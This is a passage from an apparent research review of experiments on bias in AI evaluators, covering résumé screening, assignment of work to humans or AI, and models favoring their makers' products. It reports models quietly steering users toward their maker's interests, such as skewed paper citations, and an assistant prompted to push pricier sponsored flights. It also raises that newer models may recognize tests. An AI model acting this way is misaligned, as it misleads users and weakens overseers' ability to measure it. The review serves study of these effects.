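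The simulation used summaries that the models had written from scratch, so some of the advantage may again come from extra facts. It also assumed that half of the applicants use the evaluator's model. If only one applicant in a hundred used it, the other 99 would lose little, but if nearly everyone did, the few who wrote for themselves would bear the whole disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for the cost of access to a good model when people need one just to get fair consideration.

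### Two attempts to reduce the bias in hiring

Xu and colleagues first tried telling the evaluator not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, and to "focus only on the quality of the content". Llama 3.3's bias fell from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's fell only from 82 to 61 and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60. At 61 points, GPT-4o would still choose its own summary over a human one of equal quality four times in five. The instruction is easy to add, but its effect varies so much between models that an employer would have to test it on the model it uses.

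They then had each evaluator vote with two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little or no preference for their own text. The bias fell to 30 points for GPT-4o, 23 for Llama 3.3 and 29 for DeepSeek-V3. Xu and colleagues report relative reductions of 17% to 63% across both methods, although voting cut Llama 3.3's bias by 71%.

Voting looks like the stronger remedy, but the figures may overstate its benefit. A small model can show no bias because it judges fairly or because it guesses. The regression explained less than 1% of the variation in the 1B model's choices, against more than 90% for GPT-4o, which suggests that the 1B model was guessing. Adding two voters that choose at random halves the main evaluator's preference, whether that preference is prejudice or good judgment. If the main evaluator picks its own text with probability p, the panel picks it with probability 0.25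 + 0.5p. By the same formula, if the evaluator found the better résumé 90% of the time, the panel would find it only 70% of the time. The reported reductions are larger than one half, so the small models probably did more than guess. But a fall in bias does not show that the panel chose better candidates, and an employer would want to know whether it did before adopting voting.

### Self-recognition and familiarity

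Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in 2024 that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could identify their own summaries of news articles more often than chance. Models that were better at this also favored their own summaries more, and when the researchers trained models to recognize their own text, self-preference rose along with that ability. Xu and colleagues based both of their fixes on this idea, but the partial success of the fixes only weakly supports it, because an instruction to focus on content could help even a model that can't recognize its own text, and voting dilutes a preference whatever its cause.

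The main alternative is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each next word or word fragment, called a token, and its perplexity measures how surprising it finds a whole text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens, and predictable text has low perplexity. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, and so is much of what other models write. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback on students' work, adopts this explanation from Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges give higher ratings to text with lower perplexity. A preference for predictable text would explain why GPT-4o rates DeepSeek's summaries highly. It would also mean an employer cannot solve the problem by using one model to write and another to judge.

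If familiarity fully explained the preference, it should disappear between texts that the judge finds equally predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with nine judges that checked outputs against lists of criteria. It measured the preference as a ratio that exceeds 1 when a judge favors its own outputs. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on programming problems, so something besides familiarity contributed to the preference there. On medical conversations it was 1.03, leaving very little preference to attribute to other causes.

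The same study asked each judge which outputs it had written. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own outputs that it recognized, and lower for those it did not. That fits the self-recognition account, but a judge that rates its own work highly might claim any output it considers good. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which such guessing from quality outweighed real recognition. The judge could then be taking a text for its own because it likes the text, the reverse of what Panickssery and colleagues proposed.

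*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates who wrote a text from who the judge believes wrote it. Once the analysis accounted for quality and each judge's strictness, the judges no longer significantly favored their own work. Yet labels naming an author changed the scores of identical texts, which familiarity cannot explain. A model's bias toward itself may therefore affect its scores only when it can tell, or is told, whose work it is reading. The study notes that its unlabeled material may have given the judges too little to recognize.

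### Real quality and shared mistakes

Good judgment can also look like self-preference, because a capable model both writes good answers and recognizes them. Roytburg and colleagues corrected for this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. This removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for themselves on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On programming tasks, the correction moved Qwen 2.5 72B from among the least biased models to the most biased, so an employer that relied on the uncorrected ranking could have chosen a poor evaluator.

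*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models as judges of answers to medical questions. It compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give that same answer, so the answer's quality cannot explain the difference unless the outside judges are wrong about it. Every judge ranked itself higher than the others ranked it, including models whose answers seldom came first. The effect remained after adjustment for position and for how generous each judge was. For seven of the eight, it also remained without scoring criteria. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%.

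This is better evidence of self-preference than a raw selection rate, but it doesn't show that the judges recognized their own style. A model that has wrongly learned that a certain drug is the right treatment will recommend it in an answer and then approve the answer for the same reason. Hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent this, because the model doesn't need to recognize the answer as its own. In hiring, a model that has learned a fixed standard for a strong résumé would both write résumés that meet it and favor them when judging. That could produce much of what Xu and colleagues found, including the preference for other models' text if the models have learned similar standards.

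These explanations probably apply to different degrees in different tasks. Models often like each other's résumés and product descriptions as much as their own, so familiarity or a shared idea of good writing fits those results better than self-recognition does. Self-recognition is more plausible for the programming results. Under any of these explanations, someone who writes without a model would still be at a disadvantage, unless the machine's version really is better for the purpose.

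### Whether the results hold on 2026 models

The models in the experiments by Laurito and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues all date from 2024 or earlier. The 89% figure for products and the 82-point bias for résumés are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect is in the models employers now use. Xu and colleagues argue that models will still be used on both sides of hiring after any particular version is replaced, which is a reason to expect the problem to continue but doesn't show how large it is.

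Studies from 2026 show that self-preference in general has not gone away. The medical study, from November, found it in all eight judges, and the study of programming and medical conversations found it even among texts of similar predictability. In the study of author labels, however, judges showed no significant self-preference when the texts had no labels. None of the three compares a job applicant's own writing with a model's.

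As models improve, some changes may increase self-preference and others may reduce it. In the résumé experiment, the bias rose with size within the Llama family, from nothing at 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to 79 points at 70 billion. Newer models are also good at detecting machine text, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), whose tests include Claude Fable 5.2, reports that they can do so from a single sample. However, better judges make fewer of the uncertain choices that inflated earlier estimates, and a model that can identify an author can also more reliably follow an instruction to disregard who wrote a text, if it has learned to comply. Repeating the polishing test on a current model would show which effect is stronger in résumé screening, since that test keeps the applicant's facts the same.

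## Experiments on giving work to a human or an AI

An AI evaluator that assigns tasks or advises on automation can favor AI labor even if it has no preference for machine-written text. Researchers test for this by telling a model how well a person and an AI system perform, or asking it to estimate their performance, and recording which one it chooses. Models from 2024 clearly favored algorithms. Newer models favor them much less when they see a clear performance record, but there is little evidence on how they choose when the record is vague, as it often is at work.

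### Stated trust and actual bets in 2024

Bo and colleagues ran two experiments on eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. In one, each model rated how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. The tasks included diagnosing a disease, predicting employee performance, and hiring and firing. The models got no information about how well either performed. All eight rated the human higher on average, by from 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 31 points (Llama 3 70B). The gap grew when the researchers called the algorithm an "LLM agent".

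In the other experiment, which covered six of the tasks, the models bet on either a human expert or an algorithm. One had a record of 90% accuracy and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that followed the records would have bet on the algorithm half the time. The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would commit another crime. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the human in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

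When Bo and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with both predictors described as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference for either one. The words "human" and "algorithm" therefore probably caused the difference.

The table shows how often a model would bet on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the regressions that Bo and colleagues fitted to the 2024 results and to a January 2026 rerun.

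| Models | Algorithm was better | Human was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 78% | 31% |
| 2024, larger | 97% | 68% |
| 2026, smaller | 98% | 93% |
| 2026, larger | over 99% | 96% |

The smaller 2024 models usually bet against a human who had been right nine times out of ten. Size was not the only factor, since GPT-4 Turbo mostly chose correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B chose roughly at random.

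Bo and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks ChatGPT whether to replace employees with automated tools. Asking a 2024 model how much it trusted people and algorithms would have misled her about how it would choose between them. On the six tasks used in both experiments, the median model rated the human above the algorithm 2.6 times as often as it bet on the human.

### The January 2026 rerun

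For the rerun, Bo and colleagues used a larger and a smaller model from each of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The models' bets favored algorithms less than before, but if the remaining preference (p = 0.06) is real, it still matters for an evaluator that makes many decisions. By the same regression, the smaller models would wrongly favor the algorithm about four times as often as they would wrongly favor the human.

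Stated trust moved the other way. The average gap in trust between the human and the algorithm was close to zero, and only GPT-5 had a significant gap, which favored algorithms. Yet all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. This can happen if a model rates the algorithm slightly higher on many tasks and the human much higher on a few. For example, if a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 20 tasks and the human 14 points higher on the other 7, the average gap is almost zero, but a manager who asked the model which to use would be told to use the algorithm about three times in four.

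In the earlier year, the models said they trusted people but bet on algorithms, while in the later year they expressed a stronger preference for algorithms than their bets showed. Stated trust did not reliably indicate how a model would assign work in either year.

Part of the 2024 bias may have come from poor counting. A model that can't work out which column of predictions has more correct answers can only choose by the names, and these models may have associated algorithms with accurate prediction. That would explain why the bias shrank as models became better at reading the records. If so, the bias could return when the evidence is hard to compare, such as a manager's written comments about an employee and usage statistics for an AI agent. The rerun did not test such cases.

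### When only the label changes

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, tested whether a label also affects how much a model relies on advice. They gave GPT-4 two predictions and the results of the previous round, then asked for a final prediction. They scored the weight given to each source from 0 to 100, with a higher score the closer the final prediction was to that source's. After adjusting for previous errors, sources labeled as human got about 1.5 points less weight than unlabeled sources, while sources labeled as machine learning got almost the same weight as unlabeled ones.

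The effect is small. If one source predicts a price of $100 and the other $110, a shift of 1.5 points changes the answer by 15 cents. The effect was larger, about 2.5 points, when the human came second and had a worse record.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 penalized human errors more than algorithmic ones, but their regression doesn't support this. Each extra unit of error reduced the weight on a human source by 0.29 points and on a machine-learning source by 0.30. The machine-learning source's starting weight was about 1.8 points higher.

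Authorship labels lead models to favor writing credited to people. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), human judges compared passages by GPT-4 with human-written ones on how well they matched a literary style. They picked GPT-4's passage 48% of the time when the labels were correct and 62% when the labels were swapped. AI judges also favored whichever passage had the human label, even when the other label credited "an award-winning AI". *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had language models score 90 texts under different filenames and found a small but persistent preference for human authors over language models. This general preference often mattered less than how a particular label affected a particular text.

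The models seem to treat the label as a clue to quality, associating algorithms with good prediction and people with good writing, and these results don't fit a general preference for AI. If so, the direction of any bias will depend on the job. For example, an assistant might overrate an AI agent at forecasting demand and underrate it at writing to customers.

### Accuracy and the worker's enjoyment

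In the betting experiment, accuracy was the only sensible basis for choosing. Collins and colleagues added a second factor, the worker's enjoyment. In their experiment, 800 people and 21 models played a manager assigning special projects to an employee or an AI system. The two never differed by more than 35 points in expected accuracy. The enjoyment score ran from −100 to 100 and compared the project with the employee's usual work.

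Collins and colleagues modeled the probability that the project goes to the human as

P(human) = σ(offset + a × D + e × J)

Here D is the human's expected accuracy minus the AI's, and J is the enjoyment score. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and zero becomes 50%. The coefficients a and e show how strongly accuracy and enjoyment affect the choice. Their ratio, a/e, is the exchange rate, or the number of enjoyment points that make up for one point of accuracy.

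For the 200 people who heard nothing about a project's importance, the exchange rate was 3.46, meaning that 3.46 points of enjoyment made up for a one-point gap. The enjoyment score stops at 100, so even a project that the employee would love could make up for a gap of only about 29 points. People gave more weight to sparing an employee unpleasant work (an exchange rate of 3.01) than to providing enjoyable work (4.05).

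The other 600 people learned whether each project had low, medium or high stakes for the organization. Their exchange rate rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. Most models reacted more strongly, with a median rise from low to high stakes of 18.1, compared with 3.2 among people. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave it less. At high stakes, five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Llama 3.3 70B, never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of the employee's enjoyment.

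The models also differed from one another. When the prompt did not mention stakes, 13 of the 21 had exchange rates significantly different from people's. Eight gave accuracy more weight than people did, with exchange rates from about 4 to 25, and five gave it less. Two companies that gave the same facts to different models could therefore end up dividing work between humans and AI differently.

A single word in the prompt can also change that division. If an HR vendor's software marks every project as high-stakes, most of these models will give almost no weight to how the employee feels about the project. Their decisions would then depend almost entirely on the accuracy figures, which the AI agent's vendor may supply.

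### Favor at equal accuracy

A bias toward AI labor would appear in the offset. Favoring the more accurate worker is not such a bias. When both workers are equally accurate and the project is exactly as enjoyable as the employee's usual work, the other two terms are zero, so only the offset matters. A negative offset means that the AI gets more than half of these tied projects.

Dividing the offset by a converts it into points of accuracy. For people, a was about 0.09, so with an offset of −0.45, the human would have to be 5 points more accurate than the AI to have an even chance of getting a project. The AI would get 61% of tied projects.

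Collins and colleagues fitted an offset for people and for the models, but report no values for it in their text or tables. The published numbers therefore don't show whether any model favors AI at equal accuracy. The exchange rate doesn't show this either, because a model could have the same exchange rate as people and still have a large offset.

The overall share of projects that go to AI is also a poor substitute. Grok 4.20 mostly chose the employee only when the employee was both more accurate and would enjoy the work. If the four combinations of better or worse accuracy and more or less enjoyment were equally common, this rule would give the AI three quarters of the projects. A model could follow the rule without preferring AI, because the rule gives the AI only projects where the AI is more accurate or the employee would dislike the work.

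### Waiting for people

Collins and colleagues told participants to assume that the human and the AI would take the same amount of time. In practice, an AI agent can often start immediately and finish sooner, which gives an AI manager a reason to avoid giving work to people even if they would do it better.

Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, built a simulator in which GPT-5 managed both AI agents and simulated human workers on 20 projects, such as marketing campaigns and contract negotiations. A manager that reasoned about each step as it went took an average of 46.9 hours per project. Masters and colleagues attribute the delays to later tasks having to wait for human steps. A manager that acted at random took only 2.7 hours but completed none of its tasks, so its time is little help in estimating how much time human work adds.

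The experiment shows how an incentive to avoid people could arise, but it did not test whether the AI manager avoided them, and the simulation's designers set how slow the human workers were. Suppose an employer considers an hour of delay as bad as losing one point of accuracy. A person who is 6 points more accurate than the AI worker but takes 8 hours longer is then the worse choice. If the deadline is a week away and the delay does no harm, the person is the better choice. An AI manager that always optimizes for speed would choose the AI worker in both cases, and both decisions would look efficient in its records.

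A manager can also save time without avoiding people. Masters and colleagues tested one that assigned every task at the start to whichever human or AI worker seemed most suitable. It was faster in 16 of the 20 projects, including by about 83 hours in the marketing project. It also scored higher on average for achieving the project's goals (0.50 compared with 0.31), but lower for following rules and other constraints (0.48 compared with 0.59). Starting the human steps earlier can recover some of the lost time, but with some loss of control.

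### Advice about AI

Managers also ask models broader questions, such as which skills to hire for or where to invest. In the experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues, 75% of top-five lists included AI, usually in first place. AI was in nearly every list about what to study or what kind of company to start, but in only 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

These figures show how prominent AI is in the models' answers, but they don't establish bias, and the wording of the prompts may have raised them. All the prompts asked for the top, best or most promising options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work showing that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

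Trabelsi and colleagues compared the models' salary estimates with official records and also ran a more controlled test on 495 pairs of jobs. Each pair had one job in AI and one outside it, matched by occupation, state, industry and year. The researchers swapped the job titles and left the rest of the descriptions unchanged. The AI title raised the models' estimates by 10.17% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 11.4%), although the AI jobs paid only 2.66% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programs award, by 28% more than for similar computing programs.

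This measured bias favors AI as a field rather than AI labor. Machine-learning engineers are people, so a model that gives high estimates of their salaries wouldn't necessarily replace a support worker with an AI agent. At most, the bias suggests that models associate AI with value, which could also influence their advice on automation.

*BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models more directly on AI in the workplace, in 12 languages. It phrased each question in both directions so that a tendency to agree would not decide the result. All ten models favored AI-assisted hiring over hiring by humans alone. But AI-assisted hiring still involves people, and there is no agreed correct answer to compare the models with. The models also consistently favored remote work and a four-day week, so they may favor AI-assisted hiring because they favor modern workplace practices in general.

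### Estimates of what AI can do

Employers deciding what to automate need estimates of which tasks AI can handle, and language models now make some of these estimates. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two models rate 18,796 task descriptions from a US database of occupations. A task counted as fully delegable if an AI agent could complete it to the standard of a competent worker, given only the goal and the necessary access. After weighting by employment in 146 countries, they estimate that agents could do at least part of the work for 35.2% of task time, and all of it for 2.5%.

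If the models overrated AI, these estimates would be too high. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño checked the models' ratings against a blind human rating of 300 tasks and found strong agreement (0.85, where 1 is perfect). This makes a large bias unlikely, but their measure of agreement penalizes small differences only lightly, so the models could still rate somewhat more tasks as delegable than a person would.

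A model can also rank work in the right order but score it too high or too low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared 33 configurations of AI judges with workers who had rated the same responses on a nine-point scale. On average, 29 of the configurations gave lower scores than the workers did, and the median difference was 1.18 points. Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses 3.23 points lower. If an employer used it to decide whether an AI agent's work was good enough, it might reject work that the employees would accept.

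Some judges accept too many responses even when their average score is close to the workers'. GPT-OSS-120B's mean score was within 0.12 points of the workers', but it accepted 78% of the responses, while the workers accepted 61%. Its scores clustered near the passing mark, so small errors changed many of the decisions. Whether a model's scores lead to too much automation or too little may therefore depend on where the employer sets that mark.

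### How fast the benchmark moves

The right amount of AI labor also changes as AI improves. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

An assistant that recommended a human for every project in the index would have overlooked a good enough AI in one case out of 40 in October 2025 and, 13 months later, in about two out of five, even though the assistant had not changed. An assistant that recommended Fable 5.2 for every project would still choose inferior work 59% of the time.

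The choice of AI agent also matters. In Anthropic's results, both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, half of Fable's score. A preference for AI in general could therefore lead an employer to an agent that does much worse than the best one available. Because a model's training data may be many months old, the model could also underrate current agents even if it views AI favorably overall.

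These percentages apply to freelance projects that people can do remotely. They are not comparable with the estimate that AI agents can fully take over 2.5% of task time worldwide, because that estimate also covers farming, construction and other physical work.

### Performance reviews

No published experiment appears to have had a model write performance reviews of people and AI agents who do the same job. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) notes that employers are starting to use AI assessment in performance reviews and hiring, partly because it costs less than a manager's time. Its experiment examined how AI assessment affected the work of people paid to write image captions, but did not compare them with AI workers.

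The closest evidence comes from teaching. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, human raters and a language model scored feedback on students' work, some written by teaching assistants and some by the model. The model scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower than the human raters did, and its own feedback higher. It underrated the teaching assistants mainly on how well they acknowledged students' work and offered guidance. In a performance review, both errors would hurt the teaching assistants. But the model was judging the text of the feedback, so the result may again reflect a preference for machine-written text rather than for AI labor. The study also didn't measure which feedback helped students learn more.

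Models may review people more fairly when they have objective data. *AI as the evaluator*, a summary from the labor economics institute IZA, describes an experiment in which a model and human raters saw the same imperfect but objective measures of workers' performance. The model's ratings were substantially more accurate than the human raters' and were not too lenient. When a model rated written applications one at a time, it was lenient and rarely used the lowest categories.

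This difference could distort a comparison between a person and an AI agent. Suppose an HR system has a manager's comments about a support worker and detailed statistics on the agent. The model might review the worker leniently and the agent strictly, which would favor the worker. A researcher could test whether the model favors AI labor as such by giving it the same record of work twice, once under an employee's name and once under an agent's, and comparing the reviews.

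## Experiments on models and their makers' products

An AI evaluator can favor its maker's products because it has information about who made it, because it acquired a preference in training, or because the company deploying it instructed it to promote them. Researchers have found all three effects in experiments. They have also found models with no preference for their makers' products and a few that disfavor them, so a result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

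### Word associations and a model's stated identity

Lehr and colleagues used a word-pairing task that resembles psychologists' tests of implicit attitudes. A model writes one of two AI names, its own or a rival's, beside each word in a list. Its score is the share of words it pairs in its own favor, by putting its own name beside a positive word such as "love" or the rival's beside a negative one such as "hate". A score of 50% means no preference.

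In the public apps, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favored themselves, with scores from 87% to 98%. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the model was accessed through the programming interface, where no system prompt gave it its name. Lehr and colleagues checked whether the missing name explained this by asking models questions such as which version of Claude they were. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but a model that reliably knew its own name would have corrected it.

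Because of this gap, the researchers could assign each model an identity with one line in the system prompt. The table shows how strongly the models then favored their real names.

| Model and rival | Prompt gives the true identity | Prompt gives the rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 99% | 56% |
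| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 90% | 12% |

The preference reversed in three of the four pairings and fell to near chance in the other. The line "You are not ChatGPT" often made models favor the other name, so mentioning a name was not enough to produce the effect. The name didn't have to be familiar either. When the researchers told models that they were Kingo, a fictitious AI, the models favored Kingo and the fictitious company said to have trained it.

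The preference also extended to real companies and, less reliably, to their chief executives. GPT-4o's score for favoring OpenAI over Google was 98% as ChatGPT and 10% as Gemini. Even as ChatGPT, however, it preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman, though less strongly than as Gemini.

The Kingo result matters for companies that build on someone else's model. An HR vendor, for example, usually names its assistant and mentions its own company in the system prompt. This might make the assistant prefer the vendor's products even without instructions to promote them. However, the Kingo tests covered only word associations, so the effect still needs to be checked in a real product.

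### Ratings of job candidates and AI products

A model's word associations do not always carry over into its decisions. GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs in word-association tasks, but it doesn't systematically favor men when choosing people for those jobs. Lehr and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three business decisions: hiring a marketing manager, adopting AI security software, and using a medical chatbot in a hospital. The job candidate had praised one AI model and dismissed another. The software and the chatbot each ran on one model, with a rival model as the alternative. GPT-4o and Gemini answered four questions about each option on a seven-point scale.

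The experiment covered 12 combinations of decision, model and rival. Each combination used two assigned identities and two versions of the option, with 240 queries for each pairing of identity and version, or 11,520 in total. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity.

Models favored the option that matched the identity given in the prompt in all 12 tests where that identity was false, but in only 8 of the 12 where it was true. The second figure is more relevant to assistants that operate under their real names. The four exceptions all came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. In three it showed no significant preference, and in the fourth it rated a chatbot running on Claude as safer than one running on Gemini.

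The ratings also make it possible to separate the effect of identity from a model's other opinions about the products. Let G be the rating of the model's own product minus the rating of the rival's when the prompt gives the true identity, and let R be the same gap when it gives the rival's identity. If both identities shift the ratings equally, then

- effect of identity = (G − R) / 2
- opinion apart from identity = (G + R) / 2

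When GPT-4o compared medical chatbots running on GPT and Gemini, G was 0.15 and R was −0.55. Identity therefore moved the gap by 0.35 points in either direction, and apart from this effect, GPT-4o favored Gemini by 0.20. When Gemini compared its own chatbot with Claude's, identity moved the gap by only 0.12, and apart from this effect, Gemini favored Claude by 0.26. Gemini still recommended against its maker's product, but less strongly than it would have without the identity effect.

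These differences are small on a seven-point scale. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. Lehr and colleagues argue that the effects are large given how little the models' ratings vary. They estimate that if two ratings were compared, the option matching the model's identity would score higher 65.6% of the time.

But that variation comes from one model rating the same profile repeatedly, with a spread of about a quarter of a point in this example. A small bias can decide most comparisons between identical candidates and still be outweighed by a real difference in qualifications. A bias of 0.18 toward the weaker of two candidates won't change their order if they deserve ratings half a point apart, but it will if the gap is less than 0.18, as often happens when an employer ranks hundreds of applicants.

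### Favor toward makers in newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are far behind the models available to employers in late 2026. Tests on newer models have had mixed results.

In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues had a user mention a possible investment in a named AI company and ask how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google. Because a model might reasonably have taken this as a question about one company's prospects, the researchers ran a second test that asked about the whole industry and named the company only in a tag at the end of a tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favorable to Anthropic's line of work when the tag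 was Anthropic.

The favoritism can be hard for a user to notice. In another test, a user was choosing between their current, interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer, and asked only for research papers on whether interesting work matters. According to one well-known paper, employees can reshape dull jobs into more meaningful ones. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also made leaving the current job look better when Anthropic was making the offer. Each reading list looked normal by itself. Fable 5 did mention a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers about Anthropic's offers, whereas the other models hardly ever did. Betley and colleagues caution that they developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of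 companies.

Other tests have given conflicting results about which models are partial. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had models evaluate cybersecurity plans by four AI systems after swapping the systems' names. On average, putting an evaluator's own name on a plan did not change the plan's score. Such a result is informative only if the evaluators could identify their own names, because a model that can't has no basis for favoring its own.

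In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured how much more favorably each company's models treated its own controversies, after adjusting for how harsh each model was in general and how damaging each story was. On a scale where 1 is total partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant partiality. OpenAI's models were slightly partial here, but in the tests by Betley and colleagues they were neutral about investments, so an employer can't use how a model discusses its maker's scandals to predict how it will treat its maker's products.

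At each of the four companies with partial models, the newest model was the least partial. Finke and Casper suggest that this could be real improvement, a coincidence, or a sign that newer models recognize tests. They can't tell whether the companies intended the partiality. A company could cause it by accident, for example by training on documents in which employees write warmly about their employer.

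### Choosing a vendor's services when writing code

Catal and colleagues measured vendor bias using 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files, transcribing speech or managing passwords, each of which needed an outside service that several vendors offer. Ten models had ties to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, Microsoft or OpenAI. The researchers treated Microsoft and OpenAI as one group because of their partnership. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast were the controls because their makers had no known tie to any of these vendors. Each scenario had four subtasks and three prompt styles, and each model answered every prompt five times, which produced 15,600 programs.

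For each scenario, the researchers calculated

vendor bias = P(vendor's service | affiliated model) − P(vendor's service | control models)

They then averaged the results across scenarios, giving more weight to scenarios with more outputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its programs, and the three control models used them in an average of 28.2%, so its bias toward Google was 18.8 percentage points.

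Subtracting the control rate matters because every model chooses some services often. For example, Mistral's model chose Google 34% of the time, more often than Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The table gives the bias in percentage points for single answers and for larger projects where a model worked as an agent.

| Model | Vendor | Single answers | Agent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
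| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |

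In single answers, six models favored their vendor, two showed no significant bias and two favored it less than the controls did. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 45% of its programs and Amazon's in 12%. Catal and colleagues warn against reading intent into their results, and the differences in the direction of bias support that warning. If Amazon had deliberately trained its models to sell its cloud services, it probably would not have released one that uses Google's so often.

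The estimates also depend on the choice of control models. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services 24% of the time, 10 percentage points less than Mistral's model but 5 points more than Grok, so its bias would have been positive with Grok as the only control. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias was positive compared with any of the three controls, ranging from 13 to 28 points. There were only three control models, and the published confidence intervals don't show how the results would change with others.

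A difference in percentage points can also make bias toward a small vendor look trivial. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small chose IBM 3.2% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for the controls. The difference is only 3 points, but IBM would get many times more business from its own model than from an unaffiliated one.

### From single answers to whole projects

Each model in the agent projects had to create ten files. Four repeated the subtasks from the single-answer test, and another four handled later steps for which any vendor's service would work. All seven affiliated models favored their vendor in the repeated subtasks, and all but Granite showed a larger bias than in single answers. However, Nova-2 Lite, which had leaned furthest away from its vendor, did not take part because it couldn't use the necessary tools.

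When Catal and colleagues repeated the experiment with different agent software, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias was almost the same, at 37.2 points, but the bias of Granite and Qwen 3.6 Plus fell to about zero. The large effects are therefore well supported, but the small ones may depend on the agent software.

Projects that started with one vendor often stayed with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file in 76% of projects. In those projects, Google accounted for 90.3% of the vendor choices in the four later files. This doesn't show that the first choice caused the later ones, because Catal and colleagues did not subtract a control rate from the 90.3%. A model that favors Google's services would choose them in every file even if it made each choice separately. A programmer might also prefer a single vendor to avoid managing several accounts. Whatever the cause, the buyer ends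 up with a project that would be expensive to move to another vendor.

Showing the model a list of alternatives had inconsistent effects. In single answers, the list reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias from 31 points to about zero but raised Nova Pro's from 5 to 17. In agent projects, Gemini's bias stayed at 39 points even with the list.

In agent projects, four affiliated models used their vendor's service 67% of the time when it came first in the list, 30% when it came last, and less than 1% when it wasn't listed. An HR vendor that decides which AI agents its assistant sees, and in what order, could therefore influence the recommendation as much as the strongest trained bias in the experiment.

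### Sponsored products

In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, the conflict of interest came only from the system prompt, which encouraged the assistant to favor sponsored flights over much cheaper ones. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias for or against particular airlines couldn't explain the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Two other wordings of the instruction produced similar results.

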